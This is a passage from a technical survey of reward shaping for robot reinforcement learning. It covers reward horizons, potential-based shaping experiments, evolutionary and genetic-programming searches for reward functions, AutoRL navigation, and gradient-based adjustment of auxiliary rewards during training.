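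They analysed a simple algorithm that is given the horizon H and tries every plan of that length. In a predictable task with two actions there are 2ᴴ plans, which is about a million for H = 20 but only two for H = 1. The number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy therefore grows exponentially with the horizon, but only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states. A shaping reward that shortens the horizon can therefore greatly reduce learning time. The result assumes that the robot has a reasonable chance of reaching each state it needs to learn about, because learning takes longer when the least likely of these states is harder to reach.

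Nobody would train a real robot with this algorithm, so Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment with ordinary Q-learning. A simulated two-legged walker had about 30 actions per episode in which to walk as far as possible. They paid the shaping reward after every action, or paid its average after every 5 or 15 actions, and recorded how long the walker took to average 11 metres:

| Shaping reward | Episodes needed |
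|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each row averages ten runs. The trend agrees with the theory, but the walkers with delayed rewards also received less shaping reward in total, because each delayed reward was the average over an interval rather than the sum. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Laud reports that a shorter horizon also sped up learning in a grid with random transitions.

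In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how much of the state space the robot can ignore. They assume finitely many states, episodes of fixed length H, and rewards between 0 and 1. The designer supplies Ṽ, an approximation of the optimal value function V*, such that for some β ≥ 1, V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state s. They measure learning by *regret*, the total return the robot loses during training compared with an optimal policy.

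The UCBVI-Shaped algorithm builds on one that gives the robot a bonus for rarely tried actions. It uses Ṽ to scale the bonus and caps each value estimate at βṼ(s). If the cap shows that an action is clearly worse than the best one, the robot soon stops trying it, and stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. The largest term in the bound on regret then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, not of all states. Based on this term, if shaping rules out half a maze, for example, the robot needs about half as many episodes to bring its average loss below a given level.

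In simulations, Gupta and colleagues found a large gain in a corridor that ran in both directions from the start, where shaping could rule out the wrong half. The gain was small in a single corridor, where exploration led towards the goal anyway. The saving from 400 steps to 20 is also relative to a random walk, and a robot that sought out new squares would get through that corridor quickly without shaping. When Gupta and colleagues made the approximation worse, learning on an open grid suffered little until the errors were very large, but errors along the only route through a corridor slowed learning considerably.

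The theorem shows how much a designer's knowledge helps this algorithm, which never adds Ṽ to the reward, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot that receives an extra reward in an ordinary training run. The designer also has to start with a good approximation. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) instead calculate upper and lower limits on V* from recorded data. Their regret bound improves as these limits get closer together, but the recordings must cover every state, which is unrealistic for most robots.

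### Measurements on simulated robots

Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid that had to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. Its arms were fixed, and the policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward combined speed tracking with penalties for jerky motion, high torques and falling. The researchers added three common shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and symmetrical, straight legs. The direct version gave the robot the value of each term at every step, while the potential-based version gave it the change in that value. They trained each version ten times, along with a control that had only the baseline reward, and compared all three on the baseline reward.

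Potential-based shaping, direct shaping and the control all reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations, or about half an hour. The potential-based version learned marginally faster and finished with marginally better performance. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, against 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the control. The control runs tended to produce an odd gait with the legs turned inward, and the robot often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping fixed this.

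The two methods differed more in their sensitivity to the weights. Jeon and colleagues varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked about equally well across the range. When direct shaping had large weights, the robot gave up baseline reward to satisfy the shaping term, especially the term for an upright torso, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping held the body close to the requested height, at 0.596 metres on average, while the potential-based version ran at 0.639 metres.

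Their potential-based reward was not quite the one in the theorem. The discounted version made training unstable, so they used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learning algorithm kept γ = 0.99. This can be written as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is true potential-based shaping, and the remainder is a direct reward of 1% of the potential. For the upright torso, this direct reward is at most 0.1 per step even with the weight increased tenfold, compared with up to 5 in the direct version at its ordinary weight. The best policy can therefore change, but probably not by much. The results are not very sensitive to the weights, as the theory would lead us to expect.

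The instability also has a plausible explanation. Müller and Kudenko show that, with a positive potential and discounting, an improvement brings a negative reward if it is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. Here the threshold is about 1% of the current potential, and a robot that chooses a new action 100 times a second may often improve by less than that in one step.

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) repeats the comparison on a very different machine. The researchers tuned both kinds of shaping by grid search, then varied the weights over the same range, from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. Potential-based shaping, again without the discount, was much more robust to these changes.

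Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, found a clearer gain in learning speed. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a score learned from a language model's comparisons of its movements, with no hand-written reward. They rewarded the robot for the undiscounted change in this score. When they rewarded the score itself instead, the robot learned more slowly and ended up walking worse. By the identity above, both rewards favour the same policies if the score is fixed and the task never ends. The comparison therefore mostly reflects a difference in learning, although the score did keep changing during training.

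How much an auxiliary reward can speed learning also depends on the primary reward. The humanoid's baseline reward gave feedback on its speed at every step, so its reward horizon was probably short already. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests learned potentials on eight simulated manipulation tasks where the only primary reward is a signal for success. A task counts as solved if the policy succeeds ten times in a row. Robots solved most of the tasks only with the potential or with a detailed hand-written reward. None of the rewards was enough to solve the assembly task.

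### When a potential slows learning

A misleading potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can delay the robot in finding it. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the potential has the same effect as wrong starting estimates, which can take a long time to unlearn. Suppose two neighbouring squares both start with estimates of 1 and neither gives a reward. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step between them lowers an estimate by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001, so the robot can spend hundreds of steps there before another direction looks better.

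*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how such potentials can arise from demonstrations. In its example, a robot crosses a slippery hallway with small or big steps. The true optimal value at the start is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable, so the ideal potential adds a reward of 0.5 when the robot regains its balance. However, the demonstrators can sense which step size the floor requires at each moment, and the robot can't.

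Values calculated from a skilled demonstrator's data are 10 in both the stable and unstable states, because that demonstrator always recovers. A potential based on them gives no reward for regaining balance. Data from a clumsy demonstrator give −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one. A potential based on these values would penalize the robot by 19 for becoming stable, though no step in the task earns more than 1. Later rewards cancel the penalty, but too late to guide a robot that has just begun to learn.

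Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that any action the demonstrator didn't take might have earned the highest possible reward. This gives an upper limit on the true value of each state. The limits in the hallway are 9.0 and 9.5, far too high, but regaining balance earns 0.5 again. They also tested the method on grids with lava and a strong wind, where one demonstrator crossed by a risky route only when it sensed that the air was still. Potentials calculated directly from the demonstrations drew the learner towards that route, where the wind kept blowing it into the lava. It learned the safe route much faster with the upper limits as the potential. The choice of potential made little difference on an open grid without lava.

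They also proved a regret bound for potentials that lie between V* and the episode length H. The bound is a factor of H lower for actions that such a potential shows to be poor than for other actions. As in Gupta and colleagues' method, the algorithm also uses the potential to set its exploration bonus and cap its estimates, so the improvement can't be credited to the added reward alone.

It makes sense for the potential to err on the high side. A robot whose estimates are too high gets less reward than it estimated from whatever it tries, so it moves on to something else. One whose estimates are too low may keep repeating the first thing that works. Wiewiora warns that initial estimates below the optimum can make the time to find a goal exponential in the number of states and actions. In predictable environments, high estimates keep it polynomial. But estimates that are much too high also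 hurt learning, as happened when Müller and Kudenko's learner started with estimates of 1.

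## Evolving reward functions

How much an added reward helps depends on the learner as well as the task. Müller and Kudenko's learner, for example, needed a different version of the same potential for each starting estimate. Designers usually look for a suitable reward by trial and error, training the robot, watching what it does, changing some of the weights and training it again. A computer can automate this by trying many reward functions and keeping those whose robots do best. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Ackley and Littman had used evolution to search for reward functions by 1991, although they analysed the results only in biological terms.

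### Two nested loops

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed reward. The outer loop changes that reward according to how well the agent did. With an evolutionary algorithm in the outer loop, the search runs as follows:

1. The designer chooses an encoding for reward functions. It may be a list of weights, one for each term in a sum, or a short computer program.
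2. The computer creates a population of random reward functions in this encoding.
3. For each reward function, a new agent with no experience trains on it for a fixed time, its *lifetime*.
4. The computer gives each agent a fitness score, such as the number of times it reached the goal.
5. The computer discards the reward functions with low scores. It copies the others with small random changes (mutations) and often combines parts of two of them. Then it returns to step 3.

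The agent never receives the fitness score, so fitness can be a measure that would make a poor training signal, such as a single number for a whole lifetime. Fitness that accumulates throughout the lifetime favours rewards that help the agent learn quickly, because early mistakes lower the total. Fitness measured only at the end of training favours rewards that lead to good final behaviour, even if the agent learns it slowly.

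The outer loop offers some protection against rewards that teach the wrong behaviour. If a bonus makes robots ride in circles, they reach the goal less often, which lowers their fitness, and the bonus drops out of the population. This protection is weaker than policy invariance because it covers only failures that occur in the environments the computer tried and that lower the fitness score.

### The optimal reward for a particular learner

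Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined what such a search is looking for. Let A be a learning agent, R_A the set of reward functions it could use, and P a probability distribution over the environments it might have to live in. An agent that learns from reward r in environment M produces a history h, the full record of its observations and actions. The fitness function F assigns a score to each history. The optimal reward function is

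r*_A = argmax_{r ∈ R_A} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

The inner expectation E averages over the histories that could occur by chance in one environment, and the outer one averages over environments. The argmax is the reward function with the highest average fitness.

The set R_A has to include the *fitness-based reward*, which rewards the agent for each gain in fitness when it happens. This corresponds to the primary reward. (Singh and colleagues use "primary reward" as psychologists do, for any reward an animal has from birth.) The optimal reward therefore can't lead to lower average fitness than the fitness-based reward. Whether it leads to higher fitness depends on the agent's limitations, the simplest of which is lack of time.

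Adding a reward for each step to the right raises a robot's fitness much more over a short lifetime than over a long one. Suppose fitness is the number of times the robot in the 20-step corridor reaches the goal, and every trip starts from square 0. With a reward only at the goal, the robot took about 3,060 steps to make its first twenty trips. A robot that follows the added reward makes 153 trips in that time. But in a lifetime of a million steps, the first robot makes about 49,870 trips and the second 50,000, a difference of less than 0.3%.

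Other limitations don't go away with time. An agent may be unable to sense something important, or it may plan with a model that leaves something out. It may then settle on a bad policy under the fitness-based reward, and a different reward may lead it to a better one. The optimal reward has the subscript A because it depends on these limitations, so two learning algorithms in the same environment can have different optimal rewards.

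Singh and colleagues contrast this approach with potential-based shaping, which they argue is of limited use to an agent that can never reach the optimal policy. The same is true if the environment changes during the agent's life, because continued learning wipes out the potential's effect. However, their approach gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. A reward that the outer loop chose for one learner and one lifespan may harm a different learner, or the same learner over a different lifespan.

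### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues first tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible environments. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half open for one step, and the agent must eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. After eating, the agent is satiated for one step, and otherwise it is hungry. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

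The agent learned by Q-learning with occasional random actions. Its reward could depend on its hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on its location. Hunger and box states can combine in seven ways, so each reward function was a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these lists and scored each by its best result across several learning rates and rates of random action. This was a nearly exhaustive search over a coarse grid of values rather than evolution, since it involved no mutation or selection.

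They found these rewards:

| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Satiated, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one half open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one half open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

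The best reward function rewards the agent for opening a box, which does not itself increase fitness. It also gives more than twice as much reward for a meal when the other box is open too. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. The wait takes 10 steps on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so running back and forth brought more meals in most of the environments.

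The small penalty for hunger in the fitness-based reward also helped. A version that gave zero reward for hungry steps did much worse. With the penalty, the agents' starting estimates of about zero were optimistic, which encouraged them to explore.

In a second version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first half of that time. A fitness-based reward gives agents no reason to go near the boxes until food appears. The best reward function for this version gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 when a box was half open, so the agent kept opening boxes and had learned the way to them by the time food appeared. A potential-based reward would probably have been less useful, because the agent might have unlearned its effect before then.

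Some of the other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best reward did. These agents ate less, because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. The search rejected these rewards because fitness was the number of meals eaten. If Singh and colleagues had used the number of open boxes as a stand-in for meals, these rewards would have scored higher than the best one.

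### The foraging experiment

In the second experiment, the agent could never learn the best behaviour from the fitness-based reward. It moved around a 3-by-3 grid whose three rows were dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only from the same square. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

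At each step the agent updated a model of its environment and calculated the optimal policy for that model. The model assumed that the agent's current observation told it everything relevant. This was wrong, because a corridor that the agent has just searched can't contain the worm, and the observation does not record which corridors it has searched. Singh and colleagues considered rewards of the form

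r = β_F φ_F + β_c φ_c, with φ_c = 1 − 1/c

Here φ_F is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately gives φ_c = 0, while an action last taken ten steps ago gives 0.9. The second term is an *intrinsic reward*, a reward for something other than the task itself. Here it rewards the agent for doing what it hasn't done recently. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the researchers only had to search weight pairs on a circle. They sampled some parts of the circle more finely, depending on the results.

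| Reward | β_F | β_c | Mean number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The averages cover 200 sampled environments. With the fitness-based reward, the agent typically ate one worm and then got stuck, because its model wrongly predicted more food where it had found the first. An agent that moved at random did far better because it kept moving. The best reward gave a large weight to neglected actions, so the agent searched the corridors systematically, even though its model was as wrong as before.

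The intrinsic reward worked because it changed which policy was best under the agent's model. A potential over the agent's observations could not have done this. The agent already calculated the exact optimum for its model, and a potential would not have changed it. The intrinsic reward made up for only part of the agent's limitation, however. A forager that remembered which corridors it had searched would need about nine steps per worm and could eat more than 1,100 in a lifetime.

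Both experiments were small, and the researchers set them up to illustrate the idea. They chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile, and they included the term for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help. The researchers also chose the features, and the search only found good weights for them.

### Rewards as evolved programs

*Genetic programming* gives the search more freedom. It evolves computer programs by changing pieces of them or swapping pieces between them. Niekum used the PushGP system to evolve programs that calculate a reward from the agent's situation. Push programs keep intermediate results on stacks, and an instruction does nothing if the stacks lack the data it needs. A random change therefore rarely stops a program from running.

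The test used a grid world similar to the boxes world. Food and water are in two different corners, which gives 12 possible arrangements, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. The obvious reward function rewards only eating, so the agent has to discover that it must drink first, even though drinking brings no reward.

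Programs that used only hunger and thirst led to higher fitness than the best reward Singh and colleagues found by exhaustive search using the same two variables. Niekum explains that the evolved programs could use any values, while the exhaustive search could use only a few fixed ones. Programs that could also use the agent's coordinates did slightly better still, though they were behind for about the first ten generations. Niekum also added two or four random numbers as inputs to see whether irrelevant information would disrupt the search, but this slowed it only a little.

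*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies three situations where reward search is likely to be useful: when an agent may face many different environments, when its environment changes, and when its life is short. These situations match the limitations in Singh and colleagues' theory. William Langdon, who annotated the article for a bibliography of genetic programming, observed that the gain was statistically significant but seemed slight in unchanging environments, and was larger in changing environments and for agents with short lives. In a separate summary, Niekum, Spector and Barto claim more cautiously that alternative rewards may help in some problem domains.

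An evolved program can also be hard to interpret. A designer can see from the seven numbers in the boxes experiment that opening a box earns a reward. A long program with arithmetic on coordinates may be much less clear, so the designer depends more on the fitness score to detect unwanted incentives.

### Evolving potentials for real robots

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, restricted their search to potential-based rewards. They evolved the numbers that define the potential function together with the learning algorithm's settings, including the learning rate, the discount factor and the *temperature* τ, which controls how often the agent picks an action other than the one with the highest estimated value. Evolving them together makes sense because a potential that suits one learning rate or amount of exploration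 may not suit another.

Policy invariance applies to the evolved potential but not to the other evolved settings. For example, if evolution lowers the discount factor, a small early reward may become worth more than a large later one.

The first test was the mountain-car task, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) reports that the best evolved solution improved initial performance more than tenfold and the speed of convergence to a robust policy more than sixtyfold. These figures measure the combined effect of the potential and the learning settings, so they don't show how much the potential contributed. They also leave out the training that evolution needed to find the solution.

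The second test used the Cyber Rodent, a two-wheeled robot 22 centimetres long with a camera and a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs. The researchers evolved potentials and learning settings for battery foraging in simulation, then transferred the best of them to a real robot, which still had to learn to forage using them. Its learning performance did not differ significantly from that in simulation. A finished policy copied from simulation may fail on hardware because the motors or camera behave differently, but a robot that learns on the hardware can adapt to these differences.

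Evolution also made the agents' action selection almost entirely greedy early on, so they nearly always chose the action with the highest estimate. This fits the corridor example, where a robot with a good potential needs few random steps. Elfwing also finds it consistent with Laud and DeJong's analysis of the reward horizon.

The evolved agents also had short *eligibility traces*. An eligibility trace lets one reward correct the estimates for many earlier actions instead of only the last one. The correction shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step back, so a small λ limits credit to the most recent actions. With γ = 0.99, an action ten steps back receives about 31% of the correction if λ = 0.9, but almost none if λ = 0.3. Elfwing suggests that better potentials give more accurate feedback on each move, which reduces the need to pass rewards back to earlier actions.

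*Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, a related project by Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, used no explicit fitness score. Agents had to find batteries to stay alive and could reproduce only by exchanging genetic information with an agent in another robot. An agent's chance of producing offspring depended on its energy at the time. Because there were only four robots, each hosted a subpopulation of software agents that took turns controlling it.

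Most of this evolution took place in simulation, where this kind of selection worked about as well as the usual selection by a central fitness score. The temperature quickly evolved to zero, which again made action selection greedy. Over 20 simulated runs, agents that mated more often tended to have smaller values of λ. Elfwing takes the number of matings as a measure of how good the potentials were. The correlation supports the explanation for short traces, but the potentials and λ evolved together, so it doesn't prove that better potentials caused the change in λ.

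Uchibe and Doya also evolved rewards for Cyber Rodents while treating the task's own rewards as constraints, an approach that a later section covers.

### AutoRL and robot navigation

About a decade later, researchers at Google applied reward search to deep neural networks with a method called AutoRL. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated robots either to drive to a goal without hitting anything or to follow a path through a series of waypoints. The robots sensed obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and trained in a simulated office measuring 23 by 18 metres.

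The encoding was a list of weights for terms that the researchers had chosen. In the first task, fitness was the probability of reaching the goal, and in the second it was the share of waypoints reached. The outer loop used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. It samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that did well. For driving to a goal, it found these weights:

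| Quantity at each step | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 for every step | −0.446 |
| Minus the distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| 1 for a collision | −0.120 |
| Minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16.081 |

Few designers would choose these numbers by hand. The penalty for a collision is only about a quarter of the penalty for one time step, whereas for path following the search gave collisions a weight of −34.158. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the reward for keeping away from obstacles could also make it worthwhile for the robot to stop short of the goal. A robot that parked 1 metre from the goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle would earn −0.446 − 0.333 + 1.342 = 0.563 per step. In 29 steps, or about six seconds, it would collect more than the bonus for reaching the goal. The outer loop nevertheless chose this reward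 because the robot trained on it usually reached the goal. With another learning algorithm or a more open building, the same reward might produce a robot that parks.

After choosing the reward, Chiang and colleagues ran a second search for the sizes of the neural network's layers, scoring robots by their return under the evolved reward instead of by the original fitness measure. If the reward had a flaw, this search could have favoured networks that were better at exploiting it.

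The final robots did much better in training than robots with a hand-tuned reward and network. They scored 0.90 against 0.54 for reaching goals, and 0.56 against 0.26 for following paths. In tests in three larger, unfamiliar simulated buildings, they completed 98.7% of paths, compared with 88.3% for the hand-tuned robots. The difference was smaller for reaching goals, at 89% against 86.5%. The hand-tuned robots took longer routes, so they may have benefited from test episodes that were longer than the training episodes.

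The hand-tuned robots twirled, alternating between forward and reverse motion. This was risky because their lidar covered only 220 degrees and could not detect obstacles behind them. The AutoRL robots drove smoothly forwards. Since the comparison changed both the reward and the network, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward. For path following, the best robot after the reward search alone still tended to lose abilities it had learned, and this stopped only after the network search.

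The policies also worked on a real Fetch robot without further training. The robot covered a total of roughly 240 metres over three runs without a collision. It also drove through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself in all four attempts. The failures the researchers saw involved obstacles the lidar could not detect, such as human feet below its field of view.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the reward search would also help with other tasks and algorithms. They tested this in simulation on a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that had to run, and a humanoid that had to stand up from the ground. All four already had standard hand-written rewards. The search changed only the weights of the three or four terms in each reward, which covered progress, control effort, impacts and staying alive.

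The researchers tried two kinds of fitness. The first was a simple measure of the task, either distance travelled or height reached. The second was the return under the standard reward, which meant searching for one reward that would teach robots to score well on another. This can work because, as Singh and colleagues argued, the standard reward may specify what the designers want without being the easiest reward to learn from.

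Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. The outer loop used Gaussian-process bandits, a statistical method that estimates how fitness depends on the weights and picks new weights that look promising or whose fitness is uncertain. A comparison search kept the standard reward and instead tuned the settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate. This is a useful control because both versions benefit from a large search.

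With the SAC learning algorithm, reward search beat the standard reward on all four tasks. The gains were small on the simpler tasks, but the running humanoid travelled nearly six times as far, an improvement of 489%. With the PPO algorithm, reward search did better for the walker and the running humanoid but not on the other two tasks. Because the standard reward already includes auxiliary terms as well as distance, these results measure only the benefit of better weights.

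The evolved weights differed between SAC and PPO. When fitness was the humanoid's distance travelled, the weight for speed was about 2.7 times the weight for impacts with SAC, but less than a quarter of it with PPO. The optimal reward may depend on the learning algorithm, or many combinations of weights may work about equally well and the two searches happened to find different ones.

The choice of fitness measure affected how the robots moved as well as their scores. In the standing-up task, robots trained with SAC and selected for their standard return stood up but then repeatedly fell and got up again. Those selected for height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position. Neither behaviour is what most people would mean by standing up. An evolved reward can do no better than the fitness measure that selects it, so the designer still has to specify the task.

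Faust and colleagues also found that fitness can be too sparse for the outer loop. Few humanoids reached a standing height of 1.4 metres, and many stopped improving at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. If fitness had counted only full standing, nearly all candidates would have scored zero, giving the search little guidance. Measuring height distinguished partly successful rewards from useless ones.

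### The cost of nested training

Each evaluation in the outer loop requires at least one complete training run in the inner loop. The total number of training steps is therefore

candidates × lifetimes per candidate × steps per lifetime

The boxes experiment tested 54,000 candidate reward functions in 200 sampled environments, with a lifetime of 10,000 steps in each. This comes to about 108 billion steps for each combination of learning settings, which is feasible only because a step on a small grid takes very little computation.

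The number of candidates in an exhaustive search also grows exponentially with the number of weights. The 54,000 candidates allow fewer than five values for each of the seven numbers. Five values for each of the 23 weights in the walking reward from *Shape Your Body* would give about 12 quadrillion candidates. Evolutionary algorithms and Gaussian-process bandits avoid testing most candidates, but they may miss a good combination. Chiang and colleagues split their search into two phases because of this growth, even though the best reward for one network may not be the best for another.

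AutoRL needed far fewer candidates, but each took longer to train. Chiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of 5 million steps each. Their robots act five times a second, so one trial equals more than 11 days of continuous driving, and all 1,000 equal about 32 years. The search took 12 days in simulation, with 100 agents training in parallel. With 1,000 trials on 100 processors, AutoRL takes about ten times as long as an ordinary training run, but still uses about a thousand times as much computation.

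These numbers would be prohibitive on real robots. Elfwing named validation on hardware as the main unrealised goal of the thesis. The biggest obstacles to evolving on the robots were keeping their batteries charged and the time needed for learning and evolution. The successful hardware tests used rewards or policies that had already evolved in simulation.

Two agents that train on the same reward can end up with very different fitness by chance, so a reliable comparison needs several training runs per candidate. AutoRL trains one agent for each set of weights. If 1,000 reward functions were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution because of luck alone, the highest score would typically be more than three standard deviations above the average. This may not matter to someone who only wants one working robot, because AutoRL also keeps the winning policy. But a designer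 who wants to reuse the reward needs to train new agents on it to find out how good it is.

Shorter training runs would reduce the computation needed for the search but would also change which reward functions it selects. Faust and colleagues found that some of their best agents improved slowly and peaked only near the end of training. A search with shorter runs might have discarded their reward functions for ones that produced faster but smaller gains. The computation is easier to justify if designers can reuse the result, for instance by applying one reward function to many robots or running the finished policy in new buildings without retraining.

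Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reduced the number of lifetimes needed by learning more from each one. An evolutionary algorithm uses only the final score, but they worked backwards through the agent's life to calculate how a small change in each reward would have changed the agent's value estimates, its choices and finally its fitness. This gives a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the reward function for the next agent.

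In the world with food and water, the method started from random rewards and found one almost as good as the best from exhaustive search. It needed just over 100 lifetimes and took minutes instead of hours. However, the calculation requires a learner whose updates are differentiable, and it can't show how to improve the reward if an agent gains no fitness. In that case, Dabney and Barto changed the reward at random and tried again. The method can also settle on a reward that is better than similar rewards but worse than some less similar ones.

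Their first test, in a simpler grid with a fixed goal, also showed why a good potential is not necessarily a good reward. The optimal value function worked very well as a potential. But when the researchers used it directly as the reward, agents did worse than with random negative rewards, apparently because they found a loop away from the goal that kept earning them reward. The gradient method needed only 25 lifetimes to find a reward that matched the potential-based one, without first calculating the optimal values.

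### What followed

Later researchers used evolution for a wider range of rewards. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods that search for reward formulas and methods that train teams of robots. In one team method, evolution selects whole teams by a sparse reward for the group's success, while gradient-based learning trains each member on its own denser reward. This way, evolution optimises the team's task directly, and the designer doesn't have to rely on the individual rewards alone.

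*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) continues the biological line of research, aiming to explain how animals' rewards might have evolved rather than to find better rewards for robots. It simulates a population in which agents inherit their parent's reward function with mutations and learn from it throughout their lives. Agents that keep their energy up live longer and have more children. Positive rewards for food evolved without an explicit fitness score.

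In robotics, language models now do part of the search by writing a reward function in code, which they can revise based on the robot's performance. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as removing the main manual bottleneck, but with a risk that agents will exploit flaws in the reward. Each candidate may still need its own training run, so a better source of candidates reduces the amount of nested training only if the search needs fewer of them.

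Other methods change the reward within a single training run. *EvoRS* (2026), which isn't a robotics method, pauses after every N policy updates to check how the current reward system is working. If there is evidence that the reward should change, it proposes several alternatives and compares their effects before choosing one. The same policy then continues training with the new reward.

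## Adjusting auxiliary rewards while the robot learns

An evolutionary search has to train a new robot for nearly every reward function it tries. Adjusting the auxiliary reward during a single training run takes less computation. It may also suit the robot better, because the reward a robot needs can change as it becomes more skilled. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, give the example of a collision penalty, which at first teaches a robot to move carefully but can later keep it needlessly far from obstacles.

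*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* writes all such methods in one form:

R′ₖ = R + F(ηₖ), with ηₖ₊₁ = U(ηₖ, Iₖ₊₁)

ηₖ stands for the adjustable numbers in the auxiliary reward F after k updates. I is the information available at the time, such as the robot's recent success rate, and U is the rule that turns this information into new numbers. The framework counts shaping as dynamic only if F changes after training has begun. A potential that depends on which step of a plan the robot has reached is still a fixed function, even though its value can change as the robot acts.

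### Differentiating through a policy update

One choice of U uses calculus. Let θ be the numbers that define the policy, usually the weights of a neural network. J_primary(θ) is the policy's expected primary return, and J_shaped(θ, η) is its expected return under the shaped reward. The problem has two levels:

choose η to maximise J_primary(θ*(η)), where θ*(η) is the θ that maximises J_shaped(θ, η)

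These levels correspond to the outer and inner loops of an evolutionary search. Solving the problem exactly would take a complete training run for every η. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoid this by considering only one policy update at a time:

1. The robot collects experience with its current policy.
2. The program updates the policy on the shaped reward: θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_shaped(θ, η).
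3. It calculates how a small change in η would have changed the primary return of the updated policy, using the chain rule: ∇_η J_primary(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_primary(θ′) · ∇_η θ′.
4. It moves η a small step in that direction.

The first factor in step 3 describes how the primary return depends on the new policy. Estimating it would normally take a second batch of experience, so Zheng and colleagues reuse the first batch and correct for the difference between the old and new policies. The second factor describes how the auxiliary reward affected the update. For an action a taken in state s at time t, it is

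∇_η θ′ = αλ Σ_{i≥t} γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇_η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where r_η is the auxiliary reward, λ is its weight and π_θ(a|s) is the probability of the action. The primary reward has dropped out because it doesn't depend on η. In effect, the program raises the auxiliary reward for moves when this makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that lead to a high primary return.

Suppose a robot makes a single choice between left and right, and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). Going right has a primary reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of η, and going left earns nothing. With θ = 0, η = 0 and α = λ = 1, the policy update adds p(1 − p)(1 + η) = 0.25 to θ, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.562. The first factor uses the new p and is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. The second uses the old p and is p(1 − p) = 0.25. Their product, about 0.06, is positive, so the program increases η, and the next policy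 update will be larger.

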